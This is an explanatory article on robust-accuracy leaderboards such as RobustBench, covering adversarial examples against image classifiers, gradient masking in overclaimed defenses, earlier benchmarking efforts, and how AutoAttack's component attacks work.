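# Robust-accuracy leaderboards and what they counted as progress in adversarial defenses

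## What a robust-accuracy leaderboard measures

An image classifier is a program, now almost always a neural network, that sorts pictures into a fixed list of classes such as airplane, cat, frog and truck. Researchers usually test it on pictures that were not in its training data and count the correct labels. A robust-accuracy leaderboard is a public table that ranks classifiers by a harder test, in which an attacker may first alter each picture slightly to make the classifier mislabel it. The best-known leaderboard is RobustBench, which a group of European and American researchers launched in 2020.

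High accuracy on unaltered pictures does not show that a network can resist attacks. For comparison, RobustBench includes one network that was not trained to resist them. It labels 94.78% of the unaltered test pictures correctly, but none when an attacker may change every colour value by up to about 3% of its range.

### The attacker and the budget

An adversarial example is an input to which someone has deliberately made a small change so that a model misclassifies it. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues noted in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) that changes too small for a person to notice can fool a network that labels the original picture correctly. How easily an attacker can do this depends on what they know and which changes to the input they are allowed to make, so any claim of robustness needs a threat model that specifies both.

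Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, add the attacker's goal to the list. Some attackers succeed with any wrong label, but someone who writes malware gains only if a detector labels it harmless. RobustBench counts any wrong label as a success for the attacker. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues also argue that a defense needs a threat model even when security is not the motive, because without one no experiment could contradict the claim that the defense works.

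A white-box attack uses full knowledge of the model, including its gradients, which show how a small change in each input value would change the output. A black-box attacker can only submit images and read the model's outputs. RobustBench assumes a white-box attacker. Security engineers have long followed Kerckhoffs' principle, which holds that a system should not depend on keeping its design secret, and Carlini and colleagues apply it to classifiers. A defense that withstands an attacker with full knowledge also withstands one with less, but the reverse does not hold.

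A classifier receives a picture as a list of numbers. CIFAR-10, the dataset behind the busiest RobustBench leaderboard, has pictures of 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values each. That makes 3,072 numbers per picture, each on a scale from 0 to 255. The attacker adds a second list of the same length, the perturbation δ, and a norm measures its size. The largest size allowed is the norm budget, ε.

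Two norms matter here, ℓ∞ and ℓ2. The ℓ∞ norm is the size of the largest single change in the list. With ε = 8/255, each colour value may move by at most 8 of its 255 steps, and all 3,072 may do so at once. The ℓ2 norm is the ordinary length of the list, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Under an ℓ2 limit, a larger change to one value leaves less room to change the others. With colour values rescaled to run from 0 to 1, a limit of 0.5 lets the attacker move one value by half its range, or all 3,072 by about 2.3 steps each.

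Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020), in *RobustBench*, put these pieces together. Take a picture x with correct label y, and let the classifier f give each class c a score. For a given norm p, a perturbation succeeds if

$$\arg\max_{c}\, f(x+\delta)_c \neq y \quad \text{and} \quad \|\delta\|_p \le \varepsilon .$$

An attack succeeds if the model gives its highest score to a wrong class and the change to the input stays within the budget. The leaderboards' budgets came from earlier literature, where researchers had chosen them so that no allowed change should alter the true label. A picture of a frog, for example, should still show a frog.

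### Clean accuracy, robust accuracy and adversarial training

Clean accuracy, which RobustBench calls standard accuracy, is the share of unmodified test images that a model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share that it classifies correctly under every allowed change. Robust accuracy can never exceed clean accuracy, because the allowed changes include no change at all. An image counts as an error if the model misclassifies it under even one allowed change.

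The usual way to raise robust accuracy is adversarial training, which means training a model on adversarial examples made afresh during training. In 2021 Croce and colleagues observed that the best entries on their ℓ∞ and ℓ2 boards were still variants of it. Mądry and colleagues wrote the method down as one problem nested inside another:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\Big]$$

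Here θ is the model's parameters and L is its loss, which grows as the model's answers get worse. The attacker solves the inner maximization by finding the allowed change that raises the current model's loss the most. The trainer solves the outer minimization by choosing parameters that keep this worst-case loss low on average over the data.

Trainers solve the inner problem only approximately, most often with projected gradient descent (PGD). It starts from a random point within the budget and repeats the step

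$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\big(x^{t} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y))\big).$$

Each step moves every colour value by a small amount α in whichever direction raises the loss, and the projection Π brings any value that exceeds the budget back within it. After a few steps, the trainer updates the model's parameters on the altered pictures as if they were ordinary training data. Altering pictures in the same way to fool a finished model is a standard white-box attack.

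### Why the score is only a bound

Nobody can compute robust accuracy exactly for networks as large as those at the top of the leaderboards. Even if an attacker could change each colour value only in whole steps, by up to 8 in either direction, each value would have 17 possible settings, and one small CIFAR-10 picture would have roughly 10 to the power of 3,780 altered versions.

A search cleverer than brute force would help, but one that always works is unlikely to exist. Croce and colleagues point out that the exact calculation is NP-hard even for single-layer networks. *Reluplex* (2017), which introduced an algorithm for proving properties of neural networks, describes verifying even simple properties as NP-complete. No known algorithm for problems in these classes stays fast in every case as the problem grows.

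Random sampling also does little to reveal rare failures, though it works well for estimating averages. Carlini and colleagues describe a system that fails one time in a billion. A million random trials have less than a 0.1% chance of finding even one failure, but an adversary who searches for one may well find it.

Researchers therefore bound robust accuracy from above and below. An attack gives an upper bound. If it finds an adversarial example for an image, the model fails on that image under an allowed change. If it finds none, the model may be robust there, or the attack may have missed an example. The share of images that survive the attack can thus overestimate robust accuracy but never underestimate it.

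A certificate gives a lower bound. It is a mathematical proof that no allowed change to a particular image will produce a wrong label. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) defines certified accuracy as the share of images for which a verifier finds such a proof. An image without a proof may still be robust, so this figure errs in the opposite direction. The four quantities always stand in the same order:

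certified accuracy ≤ robust accuracy ≤ accuracy under attack ≤ clean accuracy

RobustBench lists both bounds for one model, a small five-layer network. Proofs establish its robustness on 32.24% of the test images, and it still classifies 32.64% correctly under attack, so its robust accuracy is known to within 0.4 points. But its clean accuracy is only 44.73%. For models not trained for certification, the certified figure is often far below the true robust accuracy, so Croce and colleagues decided to measure only upper bounds.

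A stronger attack can lower a published score but never raise it. Mądry and colleagues reported 46% for their CIFAR-10 network in 2017, and the leaderboard now lists their method at 44.04%.

### One score, image by image

*Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) describes the network that ranked first on the CIFAR-10 ℓ∞ leaderboard in April 2026. The test set has 10,000 images, so each image accounts for 0.01 percentage points of accuracy.

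The network labels 9,368 of these images correctly when they are unmodified, which gives a clean accuracy of 93.68%. RobustBench then runs AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks used without tuning. For each image, AutoAttack searches for a perturbation within the budget of 8/255 that makes the network mislabel it. The network still labels 7,371 images correctly under attack, so its robust accuracy is 73.71%.

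That leaves 2,629 failures. The network misclassified 632 of these images before the attack. The attack caused the other 1,997 failures, a little more than a fifth of the images the network had labelled correctly.

The score does not distinguish between errors on clean images and errors caused by attack, so models with similar scores can have different mixes of the two. The sixth-place entry, which blends two classifiers, misclassifies only 481 clean images but another 2,548 under attack, for a score of 69.71%. The gap between ranks can also be small, with eight images separating the thirteenth and fourteenth entries.

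### The boards of RobustBench

Eight researchers from the University of Tübingen, EPFL, Princeton and Purdue built RobustBench, starting from an earlier leaderboard for AutoAttack. Their stated goal was to "systematically track the real progress in adversarial robustness". They wrote that more than 3,000 papers on the subject had already appeared, but it was still unclear which approaches worked and which only led people to overestimate robustness.

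The leaderboards use three standard datasets of labelled images. CIFAR-10 has ten classes and CIFAR-100 has a hundred, and images in both are 32 by 32 pixels. ImageNet has larger images in a thousand classes. Each combination of dataset and threat model has its own leaderboard.

| Board | Norm budget | Entries in 2021 | Robust models in 2026 | Most robust downloadable model: clean / robust accuracy |
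|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ | 8/255 | 63 | 98 | 93.68% / 73.71% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 | 0.5 | 18 | 20 | 95.54% / 84.97% |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ | 8/255 | 14 | 38 | 75.22% / 42.66% |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ | 4/255 | 6 | 30 | 78.62% / 59.68% |

The 2021 counts come from Croce and colleagues and total 101. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) counted 186 robust models on the same four boards, more than half of them on the CIFAR-10 ℓ∞ board. The accuracies come from the May 2026 version of the software documentation that Croce and colleagues maintain. Scores from different boards are not comparable. The top score on RobustBench's CIFAR-100 board, 42.66%, would rank near the bottom of the CIFAR-10 ℓ∞ board, where the classifier chooses among ten classes instead of a hundred.

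Each row on these leaderboards lists a model's rank, the title of the paper behind it, its clean accuracy, and two figures for robust accuracy. The first is its accuracy under AutoAttack. The second, the best known robust accuracy, is the lowest figure that any accepted evaluation has found for the model, and it determines the rank.

For most models, accuracy under AutoAttack is the same as the lowest accuracy found by any evaluation. Where the two differ, the difference can change which model ranks first. The second-ranked model on RobustBench's CIFAR-10 ℓ∞ leaderboard would rank first on its AutoAttack accuracy of 75.28%, but a further evaluation lowered its score to 73.10%.

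The next column marks entries whose AutoAttack result may be unreliable. The last three show whether the model was trained on extra data, which architecture it uses and where the paper appeared. An architecture label such as WideResNet-94-16 gives the network's depth in layers (94) and a multiplier for its width (16). The extra-data column shows a cross for the top entry, although its training used 300 million images from a generative model; the note under the title mentions these images. The maintainers restrict which kinds of model may enter so that standard attacks can test them properly.

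RobustBench has separate boards for common corruptions, such as fog, blur and noise, on all three datasets. The score is the classifier's accuracy averaged over types and severities of corruption. With no attacker and no search for a worst case, this score is a direct measurement, not a bound. The undefended network scores 0% under attack but 73.46% on the CIFAR-10 corruption board, which shows how much the average case can differ from the worst case. The best models on that board reach 92.78%. Including the corruption boards, RobustBench had 127 entries in 2021.

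The project's other main part is the Model Zoo, a collection of trained models that anyone can download and run with a line or two of code. It had 89 listings in 2021 and 206 in May 2026, including a few undefended networks for comparison. The leaderboards list somewhat more models than the Zoo because some authors keep theirs out of it.

Anyone who doubts a model's score can download the model from the collection, attack it and submit a lower figure. The collection also gives attack designers more models to test on. Before it existed, according to Croce and colleagues, designers commonly tried new attacks on the same two well-known defenses, and some attacks may have overfitted to them.

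### From a higher score to progress

Croce and colleagues wanted the leaderboards to show which ideas for training robust models work best. On that reading, a new top score means that defenses have improved. This inference depends on four premises.

1. The attack finds nearly all the errors that exist within the budget.
2. The gain comes from a better defense, and not just from more data or more computation.
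3. The norm budget tracks something that we want from a classifier.
4. The model lost nothing of equal worth in exchange for the gain.

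## Why defenses were overclaimed before a common test existed

The first premise, that the attack finds nearly all the errors, was often false before RobustBench. Researchers who proposed a defense usually also chose the attack that tested it. Accuracy under attack is only an upper bound on robust accuracy, so a weak attack gave a high score that readers could not tell from that of a strong defense.

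A defense is overclaimed when its designers' own attack misses adversarial examples that exist within the stated budget. This can happen even when the designers are honest. In *Lessons Learned from Evaluating the Robustness of Defenses to Adversarial Examples*, Carlini describes the evaluations in the defense papers at one 2018 conference as serious efforts that filled about half of the papers' pages.

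A defense can also be weak without being overclaimed. The designers of cascade adversarial training, a variant of ordinary adversarial training that takes less computation, reported only 16% accuracy at a perturbation size where Mądry and colleagues' network kept over 70%. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), Athalye, Carlini and Wagner could not refute the 16% figure because the designers had already tested the defense with a strong attack.

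### Gradient masking

Most overclaimed defenses had the same flaw, gradient masking. Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition*, describe it as breaking the attacker's search without substantially moving the boundaries between classes. The adversarial examples stay roughly where they were, but the gradient no longer leads to them. An attacker can still find them in other ways, for instance by making adversarial examples for a similar network and trying them on the defended one, because examples that fool one network often fool another.

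A common cause is a processing step with no useful derivative. Thermometer encoding, a defense from 2018, replaces each colour value with a row of ones and zeros. With ten levels, 0.66 becomes 1111110000, and so does almost every other value between 0.6 and 0.7. A tiny change to the picture therefore usually leaves the encoding unchanged, and the gradient is zero.

Randomness can also mislead the search. Some defenses resize the picture at random, or switch off random parts of the network, each time they classify, so a gradient computed for one random draw may be useless for the next. Other defenses repeatedly clean the picture before classifying it. To get a gradient, the attacker must work backwards through every repetition, as if through an extremely deep network, and the gradient shrinks to almost nothing or becomes extremely large.

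Saturated outputs can stall a gradient-based attack even on an ordinary network. The usual loss depends on the probability the network assigns to the correct class, and its gradient shrinks as that probability approaches 100%. If the score of the correct class leads all others by more than about 100, 32-bit arithmetic rounds the gradient to exactly zero. PGD uses only the sign of each gradient value, so it can still follow tiny values, but it stops moving when they are zero. An attacker can avoid this by using a loss that compares the raw scores directly.

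Designers build some of these obstacles on purpose. Kurakin and colleagues point out that networks can also learn to mask their gradients during adversarial training if the attack used is weak enough for masking to defeat it.

### The defenses of ICLR 2018

Athalye and colleagues tested how common the problem was by examining the papers accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference, that claimed white-box robustness without a mathematical proof. There were nine, including one that proposed a method for detecting adversarial examples. The researchers attacked each defense under the threat model its designers had stated.

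They had a remedy for each kind of masking. For a step without a useful derivative, they ran the defense normally but substituted a similar, smooth function when computing the gradient. If the step returns nearly the same picture it received, the substitute can return its input unchanged. For random defenses, they averaged the gradient over many draws. For loops, they used a similar substitution or searched only among pictures that the loop would leave unchanged.

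Seven of the nine defenses relied on masked gradients. The new attacks defeated six of them completely and one partially. Without added adversarial training, the six kept between 0% and 9% accuracy. The table gives four cases. Their datasets and budgets differ, so only figures within a row are comparable.

| Defense | Cause of masking | Dataset | Designers' figure | After re-evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
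| Thermometer encoding plus adversarial training | Step without useful derivative | CIFAR-10 | 80% | 30% |
| Input transformations | Steps without useful derivative, and randomness | ImageNet | over 60% | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | Randomness | ImageNet | 32.8% | 0% |
| PixelDefend | Loop that cleans the picture | CIFAR-10 | 46% | 9% |

The paper that proposed the random resizing defense dismissed an attack over more random draws as "computationally impossible", but averaging over draws was enough to break the defense.

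The thermometer result is worse than it looks, because adversarial training alone keeps about 50% accuracy at that budget. The encoded network had trained against a weak attack, so it had learned to resist only that attack. The designers' own results also showed that their white-box attack was not working properly. It left accuracy at 80%, while adversarial examples made on another network cut accuracy to 67% with less information about the target.

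The two defenses that did not rely on masking were cascade adversarial training and the adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues.

### The 2019 guidelines and the thirteen defenses of 2020

Athalye and colleagues described several warning signs of gradient masking. Masking is likely if a one-step attack beats one with many steps, if random sampling finds adversarial examples where a gradient-based attack finds none, or if allowing larger changes to the image does not make the attack more successful. An attack with no limit on those changes should succeed on every image, so failure there also suggests masking.

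In February 2019 Carlini and colleagues included these tests in a long checklist for anyone who evaluates a defense. Among other things, it asks designers to:

- attack the complete defense, with a loss function adapted to it;
- try at least one attack that uses no gradients and one that sees only the predicted label;
- check that doubling the number of attack steps does not find more errors;
- plot the attack's success against the budget, up to the point where it always succeeds;
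- publish the code and the trained model.

In the first item on their list, Carlini and colleagues warn readers not to follow it mindlessly, and they call the items neither necessary nor sufficient. A defense might meet every item and still be useless, and the network of Mądry and colleagues, one of the strongest then known, did not meet them all.

Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) report in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* that almost no defense papers included an adaptive attack in 2017, about a third did in 2018, and nearly all did by early 2020. They examined thirteen defenses to find out whether the newer evaluations were sound. Each defense had passed peer review at one of three leading conferences and illustrated a different idea. The team read the papers and the code, formed hypotheses about weak points, and built an attack for each defense.

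They broke all thirteen defenses. Most added no robustness, since accuracy under the new attacks fell to that of an undefended baseline model. Yet by Carlini's count in *Are adversarial example defenses improving?* (2020), ten of the thirteen papers had included an adaptive attack. He was most worried that the defenses failed in the same way as earlier ones, often by making the gradient hard to follow, although their designers argued at length that this was not happening. Some of the papers predate the checklist, but five are from 2020, when the advice and the earlier failures were well known.

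The team picked the thirteen papers by hand, so the results don't establish a failure rate for the whole field. But it chose them before knowing the results and reported on every one. Twelve of the thirteen groups that designed the defenses acknowledged that the attacks worked, and the other did not reply.

The successful attacks needed no new techniques and were simpler than the designers' own. Some designers had reused an adaptive attack that broke an earlier defense, without adapting it to their own defense. Others had chosen a loss function that was a poor guide to misclassification, so even maximizing it perfectly could fail to find a misclassified input. In several cases, a defense combined with adversarial training did worse than adversarial training alone, as thermometer encoding had.

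No single strategy would have broken all thirteen defenses, and Tramèr and colleagues concluded that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated". Their evidence supports the somewhat narrower claim that no single strategy known in early 2020 would have been enough for such varied defenses. It doesn't show how well a good fixed attack works on more ordinary models. AutoAttack, a fixed attack released the same year, lowered almost all the published robust accuracy figures it was tried on.

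Carlini offers three explanations for the failures, none of them dishonesty. Evaluating a defense is difficult, especially for people without a security background. Each of the large conferences received fifty to a hundred defenses at a time, more than the qualified reviewers could handle. Designers also have an incentive not to break their own defense, since doing so after six months of work leaves them with nothing to publish.

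### Earlier attempts at a common yardstick

If designers have little reason to break their own defenses, other people have to do it, preferably under common rules. Several groups had tried to organize such testing before RobustBench.

In 2017 Mądry and colleagues published two robust networks and invited attacks on them. *mnist challenge* (2017) used MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, and *cifar10 challenge* (2017) used CIFAR-10. While the networks' parameters were still secret, the best attack on the CIFAR-10 network left 63.39% accuracy. After the parameters were released, a standard 20-step PGD attack cut this to 47.04%, and by August 2018 the best submission had cut it to 44.71%. On MNIST, four years of white-box submissions lowered accuracy only from 89.62% to 88.00%. These small drops are good evidence that both white-box scores were close to the networks' true robust accuracy.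 But each challenge ranked attacks on one fixed defense, so it could not show which of several defenses was best.

The competition at the NeurIPS conference in 2017 ranked both. Kurakin and colleagues received 107 defenses and 156 attacks, and ran the attacks against the defenses. The attackers could not query the models they faced, so they had to make pictures that would fool networks in general. The scoring rule was a further weakness. Let *A* be the set of attacks and *N* the number of images, and let $c_{a,k}$ be 1 if the defense labels image *k* correctly under attack *a*, and 0 otherwise. There are three ways to combine the results:

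$$\frac{1}{|A|N}\sum_{a}\sum_{k} c_{a,k} \;\ge\; \min_{a}\frac{1}{N}\sum_{k} c_{a,k} \;\ge\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k}\min_{a} c_{a,k}$$

The left side averages accuracy over all attacks, the middle takes the single most damaging attack, and the right side lets the attacker pick the best attack for each image. Suppose two attacks each fool the model on a different half of the images. The average accuracy and the accuracy under the worst single attack are both 50%, but an attacker who uses both attacks fools the model on every image. Only the right side matches the definition of robust accuracy, which counts an image as a failure if even one change to it fools the model.

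The competition ranked defenses by their average score across attacks. The winning defense, a network that tried to remove the perturbation before classification, scored 95.3% on that measure but only 11.8% against its worst attack. The best worst-case result, 53.6%, came from the 24th-place entry. The second-place team used random resizing and padding, the defense that Athalye and colleagues later reduced to 0% accuracy.

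The organizers of the 2018 competition corrected much of this. *Adversarial Vision Challenge* (Brendel, Rauber and colleagues, 2020) explains that attackers could now query each model up to 1,000 times per image, though they saw only the predicted label. For each image, the organizers took the smallest change that any of the five best attacks had used to fool the model. A model's score was the median size of these changes. The winners used TRADES, a form of adversarial training. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (2019), which describes the method, reports that the mean change needed to fool the winning model was 11.41% larger than for the runner-up.

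TRADES was a sound choice of winner, since it has held up well in later tests. But when Brendel and colleagues ran white-box attacks on the three best defenses, the defenses kept little of their improvement over the baseline models. Both competitions also had a deadline and, as Croce and colleagues note, could capture only the best defenses at the time.

The RobustML website had no deadline and listed the claims made for each defense next to any independent evaluations that people submitted. It ran no attacks of its own, and Croce and colleagues found that outside evaluations arrived too rarely to keep the list up to date.

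DEEPSEC, a 2019 platform by Ling and colleagues, automatically tested many defenses against many attacks. Carlini (2019), in *A critique of the DEEPSEC Platform for Security Analysis of Deep Learning*, objected to nearly every part of its design. The platform generated adversarial examples on an undefended model and reused them against the defended ones, so no attack was tailored to the defense it tested. It then averaged results across attacks, and even across threat models, although security depends on the worst case. Some perturbation budgets were large enough for an attacker to turn any picture solid grey.

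DEEPSEC's code also had errors. On the same model, one simple attack succeeded 30.4% of the time in DEEPSEC's version and 66% in Carlini's. In one experiment, attackers did worse with a larger budget, which should be impossible. DEEPSEC also ranked a weak form of adversarial training above the PGD version, against all earlier evidence. This may have been because its builders trained the PGD version for 20 passes over the data instead of 83.

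Chen and Gu (2020) built a leaderboard around RayS, an attack that uses only the predicted label. RayS raises or lowers every colour value by the same amount and measures how large that amount must be to change the label. It then reverses the direction for one block of the picture at a time and keeps each reversal that reduces the amount needed. The attack uses no gradients, so masking them does not stop it, and it has no settings to tune apart from the number of queries.

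The RayS attack exposed several inflated scores. A network trained by adversarial interpolation kept 75.3% accuracy under PGD but only 46.9% under RayS. However, RayS was weaker than PGD against the standard adversarially trained network, leaving 54.0% accuracy compared with 50.6%. RayS therefore detects gradient masking well, but a leaderboard based on it alone overrates models whose gradients aren't masked.

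### Tailored attacks or a fixed one

Each of these projects used tailored attacks, which give the most accurate figures but take skilled people a long time. Carlini and three colleagues spent two months on the thirteen defenses they tested, while hundreds of new ones were appearing. For the ICLR study, rebuilding the defenses took five times as long as attacking them. The figures are also hard to compare, since a defense may score higher only because its attacker was less inventive.

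A fixed attack tests every model the same way and needs no expert for each new entry. But designers know the attack in advance, and they can build a model, deliberately or not, that resists it while remaining vulnerable to others.

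## How AutoAttack works and what it exposed

AutoAttack is a fixed attack meant to be strong enough to test most models without being tailored to them. Croce and Hein (2020) argue in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* that many evaluations were poor because designers relied on projected gradient descent (PGD), often with badly chosen settings, and seldom tried an attack that worked on a different principle. AutoAttack therefore combines two improved versions of PGD with two quite different attacks, and it has no settings for users to choose.

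### Two weaknesses of projected gradient descent

PGD is a form of hill climbing that increases the model's loss while keeping the perturbation within the norm budget. The attacker must choose the step size, the number of steps and the loss function.

Standard PGD keeps one step size throughout. Large steps can repeatedly overshoot a peak in the loss, while small ones may reach only a low peak nearby, and the best size differs from network to network. Running the attack longer doesn't make up for a bad step size. Croce and Hein ran PGD for 1,000 steps on well-known robust networks, with seven step sizes between a hundredth of the perturbation budget and twice the budget. The loss soon levelled off except with very small steps, and no step size raised it as high as their own method did.

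The other weakness is the usual loss function, cross-entropy, whose gradient can vanish when a network is very confident. Croce and Hein (2019), in *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack*, show both weaknesses on one CIFAR-10 network, built by Pang and colleagues, who reported 31.4% robust accuracy. PGD with cross-entropy left the network's accuracy at 90.2%, whether each step was a tenth of the perturbation budget or half of it. Croce and Hein then divided all the network's output scores by a million, which doesn't change its predictions. After this rescaling, PGD reduced accuracy to 12.9% with the small steps and 2.5% with the large ones.

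### Auto-PGD

Auto-PGD adjusts its step size according to how well the search is going. Its only free parameter is the number of iterations, which AutoAttack fixes at 100.

The first step has size 2ε, the full width of the allowed range. With ε = 8/255, a colour value can go from 8 levels below its original setting to 8 above in one move. Each iteration takes an ordinary PGD step from the current point $x^{k}$ to a trial point $z^{k+1}$, and then mixes in the previous move:

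$$z^{k+1} = \Pi\big(x^{k} + \eta\,\mathrm{sgn}(\nabla_x L(x^{k}))\big)$$

$$x^{k+1} = \Pi\big(x^{k} + 0.75\,(z^{k+1} - x^{k}) + 0.25\,(x^{k} - x^{k-1})\big)$$

Here η is the current step size, and Π again brings the point back within the budget. The last term, called momentum, carries over a quarter of the previous move, which steadies the search while the steps are still large.

At set points in the run, Auto-PGD decides whether to halve the step. The first checkpoint comes after 22% of the iterations and the next after another 19%. Each later interval is three percentage points shorter than the one before, down to a minimum of 6%. In a run of 100 iterations, the checkpoints fall at iterations 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. Auto-PGD halves the step if either of these conditions holds:

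- fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss;
- the step size stayed the same at the last checkpoint, and the search has not found a higher loss since then.

The second condition detects a search that is cycling. Repeating three small rises and then one large fall would satisfy the 75% rule without ever reaching a new maximum.

Whenever Auto-PGD halves the step, it also returns to the point with the highest loss so far. The search therefore explores widely at first and later refines the best point. If it halves the step at each of the first four checkpoints, a step of 16 colour levels shrinks to one level by iteration 70. A longer run has a longer exploratory phase, so its loss rises more slowly but ends up higher.

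Croce and Hein tested Auto-PGD against six versions of PGD on 43 networks. The six versions covered three step sizes, each with and without momentum, and every attack ran for the same number of iterations. With cross-entropy as the loss, Auto-PGD beat the best of the six on 32 networks. This was a demanding comparison, because the best version of PGD differed from network to network and an evaluator would not know it in advance. Auto-PGD lost mostly on networks with masked gradients, where a constant step of 2ε did best. Steps that large work much like a random search with some guidance from the gradient.

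On average, however, Auto-PGD was only modestly stronger than PGD. It left 54.00% accuracy across the 43 networks, compared with 54.84% for the best single setting of PGD. Changing the loss function had a larger effect.

### A loss that ignores the scale of the scores

A classifier gives each class a raw score, or logit, written $z_i$. It converts the logits into probabilities $p_i$ by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing by the total. If *y* is the correct class, the cross-entropy loss and its gradient are

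$$\mathrm{CE} = -\log p_y = -z_y + \log\sum_j e^{z_j}$$

$$\nabla_x \mathrm{CE} = (p_y - 1)\,\nabla_x z_y + \sum_{i\ne y} p_i\,\nabla_x z_i .$$

Following this gradient lowers the correct class's logit and raises the others. But as $p_y$ approaches 1, every weight in the formula approaches zero.

Take a picture with three possible classes and logits of 5, 2 and 0, where the first class is correct. Its probability is about 0.95. Multiplying all the logits by ten or a hundred leaves the network's answer unchanged for every picture, but it has a drastic effect on the gradient when a computer works in 32-bit arithmetic:

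| Logits | Probability of correct class | Gradient weight, correct class | Gradient weight, runner-up | DLR loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 2, 0 | 0.9465 | −0.0535 | 0.0471 | −0.6 |
| 50, 20, 0 | rounds to 1 | 0 | about 10⁻¹³ | −0.6 |
| 500, 200, 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | −0.6 |

If the logits are ten times as large, the gradient's term for the correct class is zero and the other terms are nearly zero. At a hundred times, the whole gradient is exactly zero, so PGD cannot update the input.

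The last column shows the loss that Croce and Hein designed to avoid this problem, the difference of logits ratio (DLR):

$$\mathrm{DLR} = \frac{w - z_y}{z_{(1)} - z_{(3)}}$$

Here *w* is the highest logit of any wrong class, while $z_{(1)}$ and $z_{(3)}$ are the highest and third-highest logits overall. In the example, DLR is (2 − 5)/(5 − 0) = −0.6. Multiplying every logit by ten multiplies both the numerator and denominator by ten, so neither the loss nor its gradient changes. DLR lies between −1 and 0 while the network classifies the picture correctly, reaches 0 when *w* equals the correct class's logit, and becomes positive when the network misclassifies the picture.

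An older loss, named CW after Carlini and Wagner, uses only DLR's numerator. It avoids the exponentials that cause most of cross-entropy's problems, although an extreme rescaling could in principle defeat it too. Auto-PGD left the 43 networks with an average accuracy of 54.00% using cross-entropy, 49.46% using CW and 48.53% using DLR. Most of the improvement over cross-entropy comes from comparing logits directly, which attackers had known how to do for years. DLR's main advantage over CW is that it is less likely to fail badly. On one network, the best attack with CW left accuracy 21 points higher than the best with DLR, while CW never beat DLR by more than 5 points.

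A CIFAR-10 network by Atzmon and colleagues shows how much measured robustness can depend on the attack's loss. The network classifies 81.30% of unmodified images correctly. Its accuracy fell only to 79.67% under Auto-PGD with cross-entropy, but to 41.16% under Auto-PGD with a targeted form of DLR. In a separate test, Croce and Hein found that nearly every entry in the cross-entropy gradient was zero until they scaled down the logits. Atzmon and colleagues had themselves reported 43.17%, close to the lower figure, but someone who ran only the standard cross-entropy attack would have greatly overestimated the network's robustness.

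More recent work supports the diagnosis but not the idea that DLR is the best remedy. Yu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks*, trace the failures to rounding and to numbers too small for the computer to represent. They keep cross-entropy but first divide the logits by the gap between the two highest, then multiply them by a factor chosen to minimize the rounding error. Like DLR, this cancels any rescaling of the logits, but it uses all of them, while DLR ignores most. In their experiments, it produced stronger attacks than DLR did.

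AutoAttack runs DLR in its targeted form, which pushes the picture towards one particular wrong class *t* at a time:

$$\mathrm{DLR}_t = \frac{z_t - z_y}{z_{(1)} - \tfrac12(z_{(3)} + z_{(4)})}$$

The denominator has to change because the target may be the class with the third-highest logit. The old denominator would then be the negative of the numerator, and the loss would stay at −1 however the attacker changed the input.

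Trying several targets keeps the search from settling too early on one wrong class. On CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, the targeted attack beat the untargeted one on 35 of 36 networks, in one case by more than 12 points. The comparison slightly favoured the targeted attack, which had nine runs per image while the untargeted attack had five.

### Two attacks of a different kind

The Fast Adaptive Boundary attack (FAB) searches for the smallest change that alters the network's answer. If that change fits within the budget, the attack has succeeded. Suppose the network assigns a picture to class *c*. Around the current point *x*, FAB treats the scores *f* as straight-line functions of the input, so the boundary between *c* and another class *l* becomes a flat surface. Its distance from *x* is

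$$d = \frac{|f_l(x) - f_c(x)|}{\|\nabla f_l(x) - \nabla f_c(x)\|_q} .$$

Under an ℓ∞ budget, the norm in the denominator is the sum of the absolute values. FAB finds the point on this surface closest to *x* and the point closest to the original picture, then moves to a weighted average of the two, overshooting slightly to help cross the real boundary. Including the second point in the average keeps the change small. Once the network makes a mistake, FAB records the change, goes a tenth of the way back towards the original picture and starts again. Repeating this moves it inwards along the boundary to smaller and smaller changes.

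FAB has no fixed step size, and rescaling the scores doesn't affect it, because the numerator and denominator of the distance it computes scale together. Croce and Hein ran it on the Pang network that had kept 90.2% accuracy under PGD. FAB reduced its accuracy to 0.3% without any rescaling or tuning.

The original version of FAB compares the current class with every other class at each iteration, which takes a lot of computation on ImageNet's thousand classes. AutoAttack uses a targeted version that considers only the boundary with one chosen class at a time, so the computation does not grow with the number of classes. The attack still counts as a success if the image ends up in a different wrong class.

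*Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019) introduced a black-box attack based on random search, one of the simplest optimization methods. The ℓ∞ version starts by covering the image with vertical stripes one pixel wide, randomly raising or lowering each colour channel in a stripe by the full budget. It then picks a square at a random position and randomly sets each colour channel within it to the upper or lower limit. If this narrows the gap between the correct class's score and the highest wrong score, the attack keeps the change. Otherwise, it discards the change and tries another square.

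The squares shrink on a fixed schedule, from 29 pixels across to 4 on a CIFAR-10 picture with AutoAttack's settings. Stripes and squares suit the way image networks process pictures, in small patches of neighbouring pixels. Square Attack needed 73 queries on average to fool an ordinary ImageNet network, while a version that changed scattered pixels, each in its own random direction, needed 401.

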